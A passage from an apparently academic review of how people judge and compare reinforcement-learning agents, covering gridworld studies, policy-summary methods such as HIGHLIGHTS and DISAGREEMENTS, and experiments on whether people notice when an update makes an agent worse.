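Dodge and colleagues show how a chart's resolution could be calculated as the average ranking error of the people who mainly used it. They stress that their numbers are only a demonstration, and three of the five groups contain a single person. Average error can compare charts tested on the same agents, but it doesn't measure the smallest difference people can detect, because the same chart would give a smaller error with six agents that were further apart. Each ranking also puts 15 pairs of agents in order, so the ten participants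 made 150 comparisons, with gaps between 11 and 79 percentage points in tournament wins. Plotting accuracy against the gap would use the rankings more directly and give a rough curve for this game, although comparisons from the same ranking are not independent.

### Watching an agent learn

Researchers can also get agents of different quality by saving copies of one agent as it trains. *Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) used such copies in a questionnaire study of 34 people. One task was a gridworld, a modified 8×8 version of FrozenLake, a standard environment in which a character must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. The researchers replaced the character with a cleaning robot, the holes with vases and the goal with an exit, and added two patches of dirt. The robot earned 1 point for reaching each patch and 1 for reaching the exit. In the other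 task, a simulated robot arm learned to push a box of medication across a table to a target.

The researchers saved the cleaning robot's policy every 500 episodes over 10,000 episodes of training and recorded each saved version in action. They cut the 94-second recording into three clips, from the early, middle and late stages of learning, and did the same with a 192-second recording of the arm. After each clip, participants estimated, as a percentage, how far the robot had learned the task.

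People's average estimates of the robots' progress rose from each stage to the next in both tasks. Early on, people thought the cleaning robot was further ahead, but later they thought the arm was. The robots' actual progress, measured by the rewards they collected, followed much the same pattern.

Rising estimates alone are weak evidence that people followed the robot's progress. Participants knew they were watching a robot learn, so someone who ignored the clips could still have answered 20%, 50% and 90%. People's judgments of which robot was ahead also changed, which is more convincing because assuming that robots improve would not produce that change.

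Even so, we can learn little from this result about how small a difference people can see. The clips range from a robot that has barely started learning to one that reliably completes the task, and each clip contains several versions of the policy. Averaging over 34 people can also hide large individual errors. Hilpert and colleagues included the question mainly to check that participants had noticed the robot improving, not to find the smallest improvement they could notice.

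The same participants also explained how they would help each robot learn. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) report in *Teaching is a Process* that some people compared the robot's behavior with its earlier or expected behavior ("the robots aim has improved a lot"), while others compared it with what the task required ("it fails to even touch the box"). Both remarks could be true of the same robot. If a researcher asks how good an agent is, someone who has watched it learn may partly answer how much it has improved.

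### The goals and plans people saw

Most of the questionnaire was about the robots' goals and knowledge, and how they made decisions and learned. The 816 answers contained 1,105 separate statements. The table lists the main kinds, with the number of each in brackets.

| Topic | What people thought |
|---|---|
| Goals | Achieving an outcome (276); doing the task efficiently, accurately or safely (55); learning about the surroundings (13); no goal (4) |
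| Knowledge | The surroundings (89); what the task requires (86); how to do it (78); not enough knowledge (43) |
| Decisions | Based on expected outcomes (90); based on experience (65); undirected (49); no decisions (28) |
| Learning | From feedback (81); by exploring (59); by reasoning (27); no learning (12) |

The questions encouraged some of these answers, because people who are asked what goals a robot has will probably name one. In an earlier interview study with nine people, the researchers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and they acknowledge that this wording may have led people to describe the agent in human terms.

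In those interviews, which used the original FrozenLake, one inference was that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. In the standard game, falling into a hole ends the episode with no reward, so an agent that learns to reach the goal also learns to avoid holes. Much of the time, it will behave like an agent that cares about safety. But if its moves always work as intended, it has no reason to keep its distance from a hole, and will walk along the edge if that is the shortest way. People also suggested that the robot arm wanted to place the medication safely for the patient, although its reward depended only on the positions of the arm, the box and the target.

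Viewers also thought the robots deliberated. One described the cleaning robot as "calculating the right path", and another thought it had divided the room into quadrants. The robot used tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table of Q-values that estimate the future reward for each action in each state. It usually takes the action with the highest value and updates the table according to what happens. People who thought it acted on expected outcomes were therefore partly right, but it does not compare routes in advance or divide the room into areas.

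People's average estimates of the robot's progress were roughly right, even though many descriptions of how it worked were wrong. Such misunderstandings matter more when people have to predict how an agent will do on layouts they haven't seen, as they must when judging policy quality. For example, someone who thinks the cleaning robot has learned what furniture is will expect it to avoid the vases if they are moved, but a robot with a table of values for particular positions would probably follow its old route into them.

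### Accuracy at different gaps

Two studies of simulated robots measured how accuracy changes with the size of the difference. In *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), people compared pairs of 1.5-second segments that differed by set amounts of reward. The smaller the difference, the less often they chose the segment with the higher reward. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern at three sizes of difference, and people were also more willing to choose when the difference was larger.

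In both studies the researchers did the labeling themselves, so they knew the tasks well. They collected 60 answers for each size of difference, so the standard error is about 6 percentage points when accuracy is near 75%. *CLARIFY* also gave labelers instructions that ranked parts of the reward by priority, such as standing steadily before walking fast. People who had to work out for themselves what counts as good walking might need larger differences.

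Choosing clearer pairs also seemed to help. In *CLARIFY*'s walking task, an algorithm tried to pick pairs of segments that people could easily tell apart. Labelers chose a segment in 63% of these pairs, and 87% of their choices matched the reward. With a standard method of picking pairs, the figures were 53% and 67%.

A large difference in reward can be hard to see. In a robotics study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments with the return shown above each one. In some comparisons, most still preferred the segment with the lower return, because the higher-scoring one could look clumsy or indirect.

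These results concern short segments, not whole agents. Knox and colleagues also used segments when they compared preferences with differences in reward and state value on their delivery map. No gridworld study appears to vary the gap in policy quality and report how often people choose the better agent at each size of gap.

### An experiment that would measure the curve

Researchers could make many worse versions of a good gridworld agent and calculate each one's policy quality. They would then pair agents with small to large differences in quality, including some pairs with no difference, and show each pair on randomly chosen layouts without revealing which agent is the original. Participants would learn the scoring first and would have to pick one agent in each pair as the better one. Fixing the number of episodes would stop people from making up for a small difference by watching longer.

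A simple formula for the results is:

P(correct) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) × Φ(g/σ)

Here g is the gap in policy quality, and σ measures how much people's impressions of that gap vary from one comparison to the next. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, converts g/σ into a probability. People guess on a share λ of the questions because they aren't paying attention. Accuracy is 50% when there is no gap and levels off at 1 − λ/2 as the gap grows, so if people guess on 10% of questions, their accuracy can't exceed 95% however obvious the difference is.

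Resolution could then be the gap at which people are right 75% of the time. If attentive people reach 75% when two agents' success rates differ by 20 percentage points, the formula gives σ ≈ 30 and a predicted accuracy of 63% for a gap of 10 points and 91% for a gap of 40. Comparing the measured curve with a flawless viewer's accuracy on the same number of episodes would show how much of the error comes from people and how much from the limited evidence.

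One curve would not be enough, because gaps of the same size can look very different. In layout 1 of the lava grid, an agent that takes the best route has a return of 5. An agent that wastes two steps in every episode loses 2 points of policy quality. An agent that takes the best route in eight episodes out of nine, but goes up, right and down into the lava in the other for a return of −13, also loses 2 points.

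The wasted steps appear in every clip, but the fall into lava appears in only one in nine. People might also barely notice the wasted steps but react strongly to the lava. The experiment therefore needs several kinds of fault at each gap, with a separate curve for each kind. The six policies that Solomon and colleagues trained would be a useful starting point, because they have different habits but share one scoring rule.

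Such an experiment is feasible. Measuring an accuracy near 75% to within 5 percentage points takes about 290 answers. Testing five gaps for each of three kinds of fault would therefore take about 4,350 answers, or 145 people judging 30 pairs each. The experiment would need somewhat more than this, because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

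## Which demonstrations help people pick the better agent?

Agents in gridworlds spend much of their time making moves that any competent agent would make. Random clips mostly show these moves, so people may watch a long time before one agent does something the other would not. Some researchers have written programs that find the more informative moments and join them into a short video, called a summary.

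### Finding the moments that matter

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, treat a state as important if a wrong action there would cost the agent a lot. Their program, also called HIGHLIGHTS, measures this using the agent's own Q-values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

At the start of layout 1 in the lava grid, the best action has a Q-value of 5 and stepping into the lava has a Q-value of −11, so the state's importance is 16. In a cell with no lava next to it, the worst move only wastes a step or two, so the importance is at most 2.

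The program builds the summary while the agent plays:

1. It calculates the importance of each state the agent reaches.
2. If the summary has room, it adds a clip of that state with some of the moves before and after.
3. If the summary is full, it adds the clip only if the state is more important than the least important one already included, whose clip it then removes.
4. After adding a clip, it ignores the next few states so that clips do not overlap.

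Amir and Amir simulated 50 games for each summary and kept five clips of 40 states each. These clips can be repetitive if an agent's most important moments are alike. A second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state's clip only if the new state is more important. A less important moment can then stay in the summary if it is unlike the others.

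The original formula depends on the worst available action, even if no sensible agent would ever consider it. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don’t Think So*, use a later variant from Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, which compares the best action with the second best:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − second-highest Q(s,a)

This gap is large only when a single action is much better than all the others. At the start of layout 1, bumping into the wall has a Q-value of 4, so the importance falls from 16 to 1. The gap never exceeds 2 along the best route through this grid, because the agent can always step back and return, losing 2 points. The variant is therefore better suited to games where most mistakes are permanent than to simple grids.

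### Choosing an agent to play Ms. Pacman

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on the arcade game Ms. Pacman. They trained three agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which gave them average scores of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826. Forty people watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose one to play on their behalf, earning 10 cents whenever they picked the better agent. Each person judged all three pairs with each of three kinds of summary: HIGHLIGHTS, random clips, and clips from the beginning of the agent's play. The videos did not show the score.

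People picked the better agent most often with HIGHLIGHTS. Their odds of being right (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 2.38 times as high as with random clips and 12.09 times as high as with opening clips. For example, if accuracy were 60% with random clips, it would be 78% with HIGHLIGHTS.

The advantage over random clips was significant only for the agents trained for 400 and 2,000 games. Amir and Amir suggest that the two weakest agents were hard to tell apart with any summary, while the best and worst were easy to tell apart even with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading for the best and worst agents. The best agent apparently took more risks early in the game, and some people expected those risks to get it killed.

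In a second experiment, 48 people compared HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips. People were more likely to pick the better agent with either version of HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips, with odds ratios of 3.06 and 5.15. For the two weakest agents, the odds of being right were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with the original version. Many people explained their choice by saying they had seen a ghost catch the worse agent, so a single revealing clip may account for much of the difference.

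People's confidence was a poor guide to how much a summary had helped them. In the first experiment, people compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers don't know what a short summary has left out.

Huber and colleagues also used Pacman, with agents based on deep neural networks. People who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV summaries were better at picking the stronger agent and at describing agents' strategies than people who saw states the agents were likely to visit. Adding heat maps showing what had influenced the agent's decisions made little difference in most cases.

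### How separate summaries can hide a difference

HIGHLIGHTS summarizes each agent separately, which hides the only difference between two agents in the grid below. S is the start, L is lava, M is mud, # is a wall and J is the junction where the routes divide.

```
#  #  .  .  .
S  .  J  M  G
#  L  #  #  #
```

Each step scores −1, reaching the goal scores 10 and entering lava scores −10, as in the earlier lava grid. Mud has no effect on the score. Agent A learned with this scoring and walks straight to the goal in four steps, for a return of 6. Agent B learned with an extra penalty of 4 for entering mud, so it moves up at J and goes around the mud. It reaches the goal in six steps, for a return of 4.

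The original HIGHLIGHTS formula gives these importance values, using the Q-values each agent would have after learning its own scoring perfectly:

| State | Importance for A | Importance for B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| Cell above the lava | 18 | 16 |
| Junction J | 2 | 2 |
| Most important state after J | 2 | 4 |

For both agents, the most important state by far is the cell above the lava, where both move right. If each summary contains one clip of three states centered on that cell, the two videos are identical and viewers have to guess. A longer summary would show the difference in this grid, but in a larger grid with many lava cells, five clips could all show the agents walking safely past lava.

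The later formula doesn't help the program choose between clips in this grid, because it gives every state on both routes an importance of exactly 1. In each of these states, the agent could bump into a wall and lose 1 point, and no other wrong move loses fewer points.

Amitai and Amir also point out that when the summaries of two agents show different situations, viewers cannot see how each agent would have acted in the other's situations. An agent that looks clumsy in a difficult position may still have handled it better than the other agent would have.

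### Letting the agents split up

DISAGREEMENTS, the program Amitai and Amir developed to solve these problems, runs two agents together and looks for states in which they choose different actions:

1. One agent, the Leader, plays the game. In every state, the program also looks up what the other agent, the Disagreer, would do.
2. When their choices differ, the program saves the state and lets the Disagreer play on alone for h steps.
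3. The program then returns the Disagreer to the saved state, from which it follows the Leader until their choices differ again.
4. After a set number of games, the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which parts of the game they reach.
5. The program ranks all the splits and puts the most important ones in the summary, leaving out clips that overlap too much.

To rank the splits, the program has to compare Q-values from two agents that may use different scales. It rescales each agent's Q-values so that the lowest anywhere in the game becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

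Q′(s,a) = (Q(s,a) − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min)

Each agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there. The program adds the two agents' values to get V(s), and then compares the states that the agents have reached h steps after the split:

Importance = |V(s_L) − V(s_D)|

Here s_L and s_D are the states where the Leader and the Disagreer end up. The result is large when both agents assign a high value to one of these states and a low value to the other.

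In the mud grid, with A as the Leader, the agents choose the same actions until J, where they split. If h is 1, A reaches the mud and B reaches the cell above J. Both agents value the mud cell at 9, because it is one step from the goal and B's penalty applies only when it enters the mud. Both value the cell above J at 7. Their Q-values range from −11 for stepping into lava to 9 for stepping into the goal, so the rescaled values are 1 for the mud cell and 0.9 for the other. Adding the two agents' values for each cell gives 2 and 1.8, so the importance of the split is |2 − 1.8| = 0.2. The summary shows this split, which is the only place where the agents differ.

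The formula does not show which agent is better. If mud really did carry a 4-point penalty, B would be the better agent, with a return of 4 against A's 2. The split would still have the same importance and the clip would look the same, so viewers need to know the scoring to pick the better agent.

### Finding the better Frogger agent

Amitai and Amir tested DISAGREEMENTS with 74 people on another arcade game, Frogger, in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river by jumping on floating logs. An expert agent averaged 110,000 points, an agent with a poor view of oncoming cars averaged 55,000, and a less trained agent averaged 50,000. Each participant judged all three pairs of these agents using either HIGHLIGHTS, which showed each agent in a separate video, or DISAGREEMENTS, which showed both agents on the same screen.

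People who saw DISAGREEMENTS did significantly better on every pair. The p-values were about 0.00002 for the two comparisons with the expert and 0.018 for the comparison between the weaker agents. The two groups did not differ significantly in confidence or in satisfaction with their summaries.

Many people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS summaries thought the expert was indecisive, probably because one clip showed the frog leaping back and forth between logs. That clip affected both comparisons with the expert. Testing more people would not remove this kind of error, because they would all watch the same misleading clip. It would be better to make several summaries of each agent and show different ones to different people.

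The study also changed two things at once. DISAGREEMENTS chose different moments from HIGHLIGHTS and showed both agents in the same situation, which may help regardless of which moments are chosen. Showing both agents at moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS would separate the two effects. The "correct" answer for the weaker pair is also somewhat uncertain, because it rests on a difference of 5,000 points between averages of only ten games each.

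Amitai and Amir then showed 45 people pairs of agents that had learned different driving styles in a highway simulator, and asked which agent in each pair showed a trait more strongly. Participants did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS on one pair, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On another question they did worse with DISAGREEMENTS, though not significantly. One car usually kept its distance, but the DISAGREEMENTS clips showed it speeding along an empty lane, which made it look less careful than it was.

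Accidents of selection like these matter less in a longer summary. But a summary that ranks moments by importance can mislead even when it works as intended, because it doesn't show how often each moment occurs. Suppose A gains 10 points over B in a situation that arises in one episode out of 20, while B gains 1 point over A in every episode. B is better by 0.5 points per episode on average, but A's advantage looks more impressive on video. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, and here a caption reading "1 episode in 20" would be enough.

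### When the agents' own values are wrong

Both programs use the agents' own learned Q-values, so they may pick the wrong moments to show when an agent is badly trained. For example, an agent C might have the same Q-values as A, except that it never entered lava in training and still has an optimistic starting value of 6 for that action. The importance of the cell above the lava would then fall from 18 to 2, the same as at J. A summary of C could easily leave out the lava, which C has learned nothing about.

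Amir and Amir acknowledge this problem and suggest combining the importance values of several agents. Their results are consistent with the problem, since people found HIGHLIGHTS significantly more helpful than other summaries only when watching the best-trained agent. But weaker agents also have fewer skills to show, which could explain this result too.

Two agents may each rate the other's choice as terrible even though the choice makes no difference, such as when one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right. Amitai and Amir therefore add the two agents' values and compare the states the agents reach after h steps. If the states are the same, the disagreement's importance is 0, however wrong the agents' Q-values are.

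This handles many false alarms, but it can't correct a mistake that both agents share. Rescaling can also give one agent much more influence than the other. If B had learned with a lava penalty of 190 instead of 10, its Q-values would span 200 points instead of 20, and the importance of the split at J would fall from 0.2 to 0.11. Nearly all of the remaining 0.11 would come from A's values.

The method can work despite flawed Q-values. In Frogger, the agent with poor vision presumably misjudged many situations with cars, but people still compared it with the expert more accurately using DISAGREEMENTS. Researchers using a small gridworld can avoid the problem by calculating exact values from the true scoring. Researchers can also pick the demonstrations in which two agents' scores differ most, as Solomon and colleagues did. Both options require a scoring rule, so neither helps people who need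 human judgment because they have no reliable rule.

### What people infer from examples

Choosing examples is harder if people draw different conclusions from them. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) consider two ways someone might predict what an agent does in situations they haven't seen. They might look for a similar situation and expect the same action (imitation learning), or they might work out what the agent is rewarded for and then plan as it would (inverse reinforcement learning). For each, the researchers wrote a program that selects the examples most useful to someone reasoning that way.

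They tested both programs on a 9×9 gridworld of colored tiles, where each of the five colors was worth a different amount between −100 and 100. Each of 75 people saw 24 examples of the agent's moves, drawn as arrows on the map, and predicted its moves from nine other tiles.

| Who made the predictions | Examples selected for imitation | Examples selected for reward inference |
|---|---|---|
| Computer using imitation | 78% | 11% |
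| Computer using reward inference | 22% | 100% |
| People | 38% | 37% |
| Random guessing | 20% | 20% |

The choice of examples greatly affected how well the computers did but made no significant difference to how well people did. How people reasoned seemed to matter more. The 20 people who described inferring rewards got 66% of their predictions right, while the 11 who described imitation got 27%. The other descriptions were too vague to classify. The gap doesn't prove that inferring rewards made people more accurate, since those who understood the task best may also have given the clearest explanations. Some participants thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although the instructions said that only the color of the tiles mattered.

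People reasoned differently in the other task, which was not a gridworld. In that task, 72 people saw an agent choose HIV treatments based on blood tests, with the disease and drug names disguised. Of these participants, 78% described matching each new patient to a similar example. Participants predicted 45% of treatments correctly with examples selected for imitation and 33% with examples selected for reward inference, compared with 25% for guessing. The best examples therefore depend on how people think about the task.

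Someone judging policy quality has a good reason to infer rewards. After seeing B walk around the mud, a viewer who only copies its moves will expect it to turn upward at that particular junction. Working out that B avoids mud lets the viewer expect detours wherever there is mud, and estimate how many points B will lose by taking them on other layouts.

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested whether showing people mistakes improves their predictions of a robot's behavior. The study used two small gridworlds, one where a taxi delivers packages and avoids mud and one where a robot can save energy by riding a skateboard. All 39 participants watched the robots behave optimally and then answered practice questions. One group predicted the robot's route, another also explained its prediction, and a third saw a wrong route, explained the error and corrected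 it. The wrong routes came from common mistakes people had made in an earlier study, such as underestimating the penalty for mud.

The three groups did not differ significantly on a test straight afterwards or on a second test that 30 people took about a day later. The group that gave explanations and the group that corrected errors improved slightly between the tests, while the third group got slightly worse. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers). The second test had only 8 to 12 people per group, so the study could also have missed a useful effect. Most people who explained their answers talked about rewards and costs, and these people generally predicted better than the others, as in the gridworld experiment by Lage and colleagues.

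### Predicting an agent and judging it

These gridworld experiments measured how well people could predict an agent's actions, whereas participants in the Pacman and Frogger studies judged which agent was better. A summary that helps with one task may not help with the other.

In the mud grid, A makes four moves and B makes six. Suppose someone predicts all of them correctly except B's turn at J, where they expect B to walk through the mud as A does. They get nine of the ten moves right but miss the only one that makes B worse than A.

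Lage and colleagues found the reverse in their computer simulations of the HIV task, where one reconstruction of the agent's policy predicted few of its actions correctly but achieved nearly the same results. Several treatments can work about equally well, so predicting the wrong action does not always mean being wrong about the outcome. Towers and colleagues make a related argument for asking about an agent's goals instead of its next action, because agents learn to maximize their rewards over a whole episode and one can learn little about those goals from a single action.

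Researchers can make the two tasks more alike by measuring how much reward the agent would lose by following each wrong prediction. Narayan scored people's predicted routes by this loss, called regret, as well as by whether the routes were optimal. Under B's learned scoring, predicting that it will walk through the mud at J has a regret of 2, while predicting that it will step into the lava has a regret of 16. Counting correct moves would treat these mistakes as equal. But even regret measures how well someone understands one agent, and a person could understand two agents fairly well and still rank them wrongly.

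### Written summaries

Researchers can describe an agent in words instead of showing clips. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) turned each observation and action from 50 episodes into text and used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to summarize the agent's behavior. They tested the summaries in a gridworld where an agent has to find a key and unlock a door. One agent could see everything in front of it and succeeded in 93% of episodes. Another saw only a 3×3 area and succeeded in 77%, and a third moved at random and never succeeded.

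The study recruited 200 people and kept 192. Each participant watched two minutes of one agent's behavior, then rated a written summary and a HIGHLIGHTS-DIV video of the same agent. Of the participants, 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent. Some said the text explained the agent's behavior, while the video left them to interpret it themselves.

Participants then read or watched summaries of the three agents and, for each summary, tried to pick the matching agent from three short videos. Both groups did better than chance, and their accuracy did not differ significantly on any question. With about 96 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. Still, people strongly preferred the text without being clearly more accurate with it, which supports Gyevnar and Towers's view that subjective ratings are not enough.

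Written summaries can also make a weak agent sound better than it is. The summary of the short-sighted agent described it as efficient at finding keys and doors and using them correctly, although it failed in almost a quarter of episodes. Six graduate students in reinforcement learning checked the summaries against videos and largely agreed with them, but found a few unsupported claims, such as that one agent frequently checked for walls. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) later extended the method to longer episodes in a survival game by summarizing them in parts and combining the summaries.

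Matching a description to an agent is also different from judging how good the agent is. People can identify the random agent by its aimless movements without comparing how often the other two succeed. A written summary could include each agent's success rate over 50 episodes, which a short video can't show, but people would then be reading the answer instead of judging the agents.

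## Do people notice when an update has made an agent worse?

After correcting an agent, a person has to decide whether to keep the new version. Solomon and colleagues tested how well people make this decision and whether it matters which board they see the old and new policies play.

The task uses MiniGrid, a toolkit for building small grid environments. The agent can move forward, turn left, turn right or pick up a ball, and an episode ends at the goal or after 70 steps. Participants learned a scoring system in which a green ball earns 2 points, entering lava loses 3 and each step loses 0.1. In each of five rounds, they corrected the agent's moves on one board, and the program offered a similar policy, the one that best matched their corrections so far.

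The researchers randomly assigned the 280 participants to four groups:

| Group | People | What happened after each update |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 69 | A message announced the update, and the agent adopted it automatically |
| Same board | 62 | Both policies played the board the participant had just corrected |
| Random board | 76 | Both policies played a board drawn at random from a set of 18 |
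| Largest difference | 73 | Both policies played the board on which their scores differed most |

Everyone outside the control group then chose which policy to keep. The researchers graded each choice twice, once by the policies' scores on the board the participant had corrected and once by their average scores over the 18 boards. The average is the measure of policy quality in this task.

### What people accepted and rejected

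When the researchers scored choices by the average over 18 boards, the largest-difference group was significantly more accurate than each of the other groups. It did only slightly better than the same-board group on updates that helped, but much better on harmful ones, meaning those that did not raise the average.

| Choices | Same board | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates, marked by the average over 18 boards | 42.0% correct | 72.7% correct |
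| Helpful updates, marked by the corrected board alone | 89.8% correct | 77.7% correct |

The same-board group therefore accepted 58% of the updates it should have rejected, and the largest-difference group accepted 27%. On the corrected board, the same-board group was the most accurate, as expected, since its members had just watched both policies play that board. But its advantage over the control group was not significant (p = 0.088), even though the control group had made no judgments.

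### Comparing people with automatic acceptance

The researchers counted each automatic update in the control group as a choice of the new policy, so the group's accuracy is what a person would score by accepting every update. That score was 74% on the corrected board and averaged 65% over the 18 boards.

With this mix of updates, 65 of every 100 are helpful and 35 are harmful, so someone who accepts every update is right 65% of the time. That is hard to beat. Someone who rejects 42% of the harmful updates, as the same-board group did, judges about 15 of the 35 correctly. To match 65% overall, they must also accept at least 50 of the 65 helpful updates, or 77%. Someone who rejects 72.7% of the harmful updates, as the largest-difference group did, needs to accept only 61% of the helpful ones.

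The largest-difference group beat automatic acceptance (p < 0.0001), but Solomon and colleagues report no such advantage for the other two groups that made choices. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so automatic acceptance would look much worse if a harmful update did more harm than a helpful one did good.

### Why the same board is a poor test

The program selects updates that agree with corrections, and the latest corrections all come from the board the participant has just seen. Replaying that board therefore tests the agent on the same board where it was just corrected, which probably explains why more updates helped there than on average.

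Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, found a similar problem outside gridworlds. They asked 25 machine learning practitioners to improve a program that classifies text as positive or negative by choosing which words and phrases it should use. The practitioners saw how each change affected the program's score on one set of texts. On average, their changes did not improve the program's performance on texts that the researchers had held back. Even people who ended up with a better program made it worse at some points. Since these practitioners had experience and could see exact scores, the difficulty doesn't come only from inexperience or from misreading a video.

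For the same reason, the 42.0% figure does not show that people misjudged what they saw. Of every 100 updates, 35 were harmful, and at least 9 of those made the agent better on the corrected board. A viewer who always picked the version that scored higher on that board would therefore reject at most 26 of the 35, or 74%. The true maximum could be much lower, because 9 is the smallest number that fits the control group's 74% and 65%. Some of the same-board group's mistakes were probably accurate judgments of an unrepresentative board.

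### Do people assume that updates help?

Solomon and colleagues suggest instead that people tend to assume an update is an improvement unless they clearly see otherwise. Their experiment can't separate this assumption from the effect of unrepresentative boards. Testing a group that received only the message about the update, but could still refuse it, would measure the assumption directly. Even then, accepting most updates would not be a mistake in itself, because accepting is the best choice when 65% of updates help and someone has no other evidence.

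Evidence from other settings makes it plausible that people would assume an updated agent is better. *The Revision Bias* (2019) describes eleven studies in which people thought revised things were better even when they had not objectively improved. Some of the studies involved business students revising their resumes.

Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *No Explainability without Accountability*, found that people generally expect a program to improve even if nobody has corrected it. They ran two experiments, each with 180 people, using a program that sorted emails about hockey and baseball. The program was about 75% accurate in one experiment and about 95% accurate in the other. Some participants corrected its labels or told it which words to use, and others gave no feedback. Those who gave detailed feedback expected more improvement on the next emails. The program never used any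 of the feedback, and participants never saw its later predictions. The study therefore measured what people expect before they see an update, and those expectations may change once they see a demonstration.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found evidence against the idea that people judge a program more generously when they give it feedback. They showed 153 people three rounds of 30 images in which a program had supposedly marked human faces. The researchers had drawn the marks by hand to control their accuracy. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others and stayed at 80% for the rest. Some participants corrected the marks and believed the program learned from this between rounds, while others only said whether each image was marked correctly.

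People who corrected the program thought it was less accurate, and trusted it less, than people who did not, whether its accuracy rose or fell. They were also no more likely to think it had improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that people remember mistakes more easily after correcting them.

Participants noticed both changes in accuracy, but they noticed the rise more than the fall. Compared with people who saw constant accuracy, those who saw the 20-point rise rated the change 1.37 standard deviations higher, while those who saw the 20-point fall rated it only 0.50 standard deviations lower. This fits the idea that people are slower to report a decline than an improvement, though the effect sizes depend on how people use a five-point scale. These participants also saw 90 images and could count the mistakes, whereas the gridworld participants had to judge an update from one board.

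Someone who corrects an agent could become more critical of it and still believe that each update helps. Participants in the gridworld study may have held both views. On average, they rated their final agents below themselves.

People can also struggle to notice that a system has changed at all. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs using face recognition. The researchers sometimes switched between an older model and a newer, more accurate one from one search to the next. Only 48.9% of participants' judgments about whether the model had changed were correct. They said it had changed after 57% of real changes, but also after 62% of the searches with no change. Most searches used a new photograph, so the results often looked different even when the model was the same.

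The same people still gave the newer model higher accuracy ratings, averaging 34 against 18 on a scale from −100 to 100, so they could respond to a better system without recognizing that it was a different one. In a second study, Mohanty and colleagues told ten regular users of a photo identification site which model was new. These users preferred the new model for 54 photographs, the old one for 27 and both for 19. They didn't always prefer the model they knew was new, but it was also more accurate, so we can't tell from this result how much knowing it was new influenced them.

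Solomon and colleagues tried to keep participants from assuming that an update was an improvement by warning them that updates can make an agent worse. Such warnings may not work well. In *AI enhances our performance* (2023), people told to expect poor help from a fake AI system still performed better and responded faster when they believed they were using it. But that experiment measured people's own performance, and high expectations do not always affect judgment. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026), telling people that a computer mouse had AI support raised their expectations, but they neither performed better with it nor rated it more highly after using it.

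### The agents people ended up with

Better choices over five rounds should lead to a better final agent. The final agents averaged 9.77 points in the largest-difference group, 9.02 in the random-board group and 8.11 in the control group. People in the control group could not refuse an update, so the gap between them and the largest-difference group also reflects the value of being able to refuse. Comparing the largest-difference group with the random-board group is fairer, because people in both could refuse.

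That gap of 0.75 points is statistically significant, but it is worth less than half a green ball. If you pick one person at random from each group, the one from the largest-difference group has the better agent about 59% of the time, counting ties as half. The largest-difference group's agents also scored higher than the same-board group's, but Solomon and colleagues do not report that difference as significant.

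People then chose whether to play the next game themselves or let the agent play for a bonus. The largest-difference group let the agent play most often. The test statistics imply that its rate was about 16 percentage points higher than the random-board group's, 13 points higher than the same-board group's and 12 points higher than the control group's. Only the difference from the random-board group was significant (p = 0.02), and the tests were one-sided, which makes significance easier to reach.

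Within the largest-difference group, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who played themselves (p = 0.006). Solomon and colleagues did not find this difference in the other groups and suggest that the demonstrations helped people rely on the agent when it was good enough. It would be a stronger test to check whether the difference was significantly larger in this group than in the others, since a difference can reach significance in one group and narrowly miss it in the others.

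The largest-difference group also rated its agents higher on average (3.64 out of 7) than the same-board group (3.13) or the control group (3.09) did. This may be partly because its agents were better.

### Satisfaction with the demonstrations

People's satisfaction did not follow their accuracy. Average satisfaction, measured with four questions on a scale from 1 to 7, was 4.98 in the same-board group, 4.90 in the largest-difference group and 4.61 in the random-board group. These differences were not significant.

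One of the four questions asked whether the demonstrations helped people see how their feedback had changed the agent's behavior. The same-board group gave the highest average rating, 5.06, compared with 4.55 for the largest-difference group and 4.47 for the random-board group. Both differences were just significant (p = 0.042). A designer who relied on this question would choose to replay the same board, even though the same-board group accepted most of the harmful updates.

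The same-board group may have been right about what it saw, since replaying the board does show what the corrections changed there. But seeing that change clearly is not evidence that the agent is better overall, and the questionnaire did not ask people whether they could tell if it was.

### Several choices from each person

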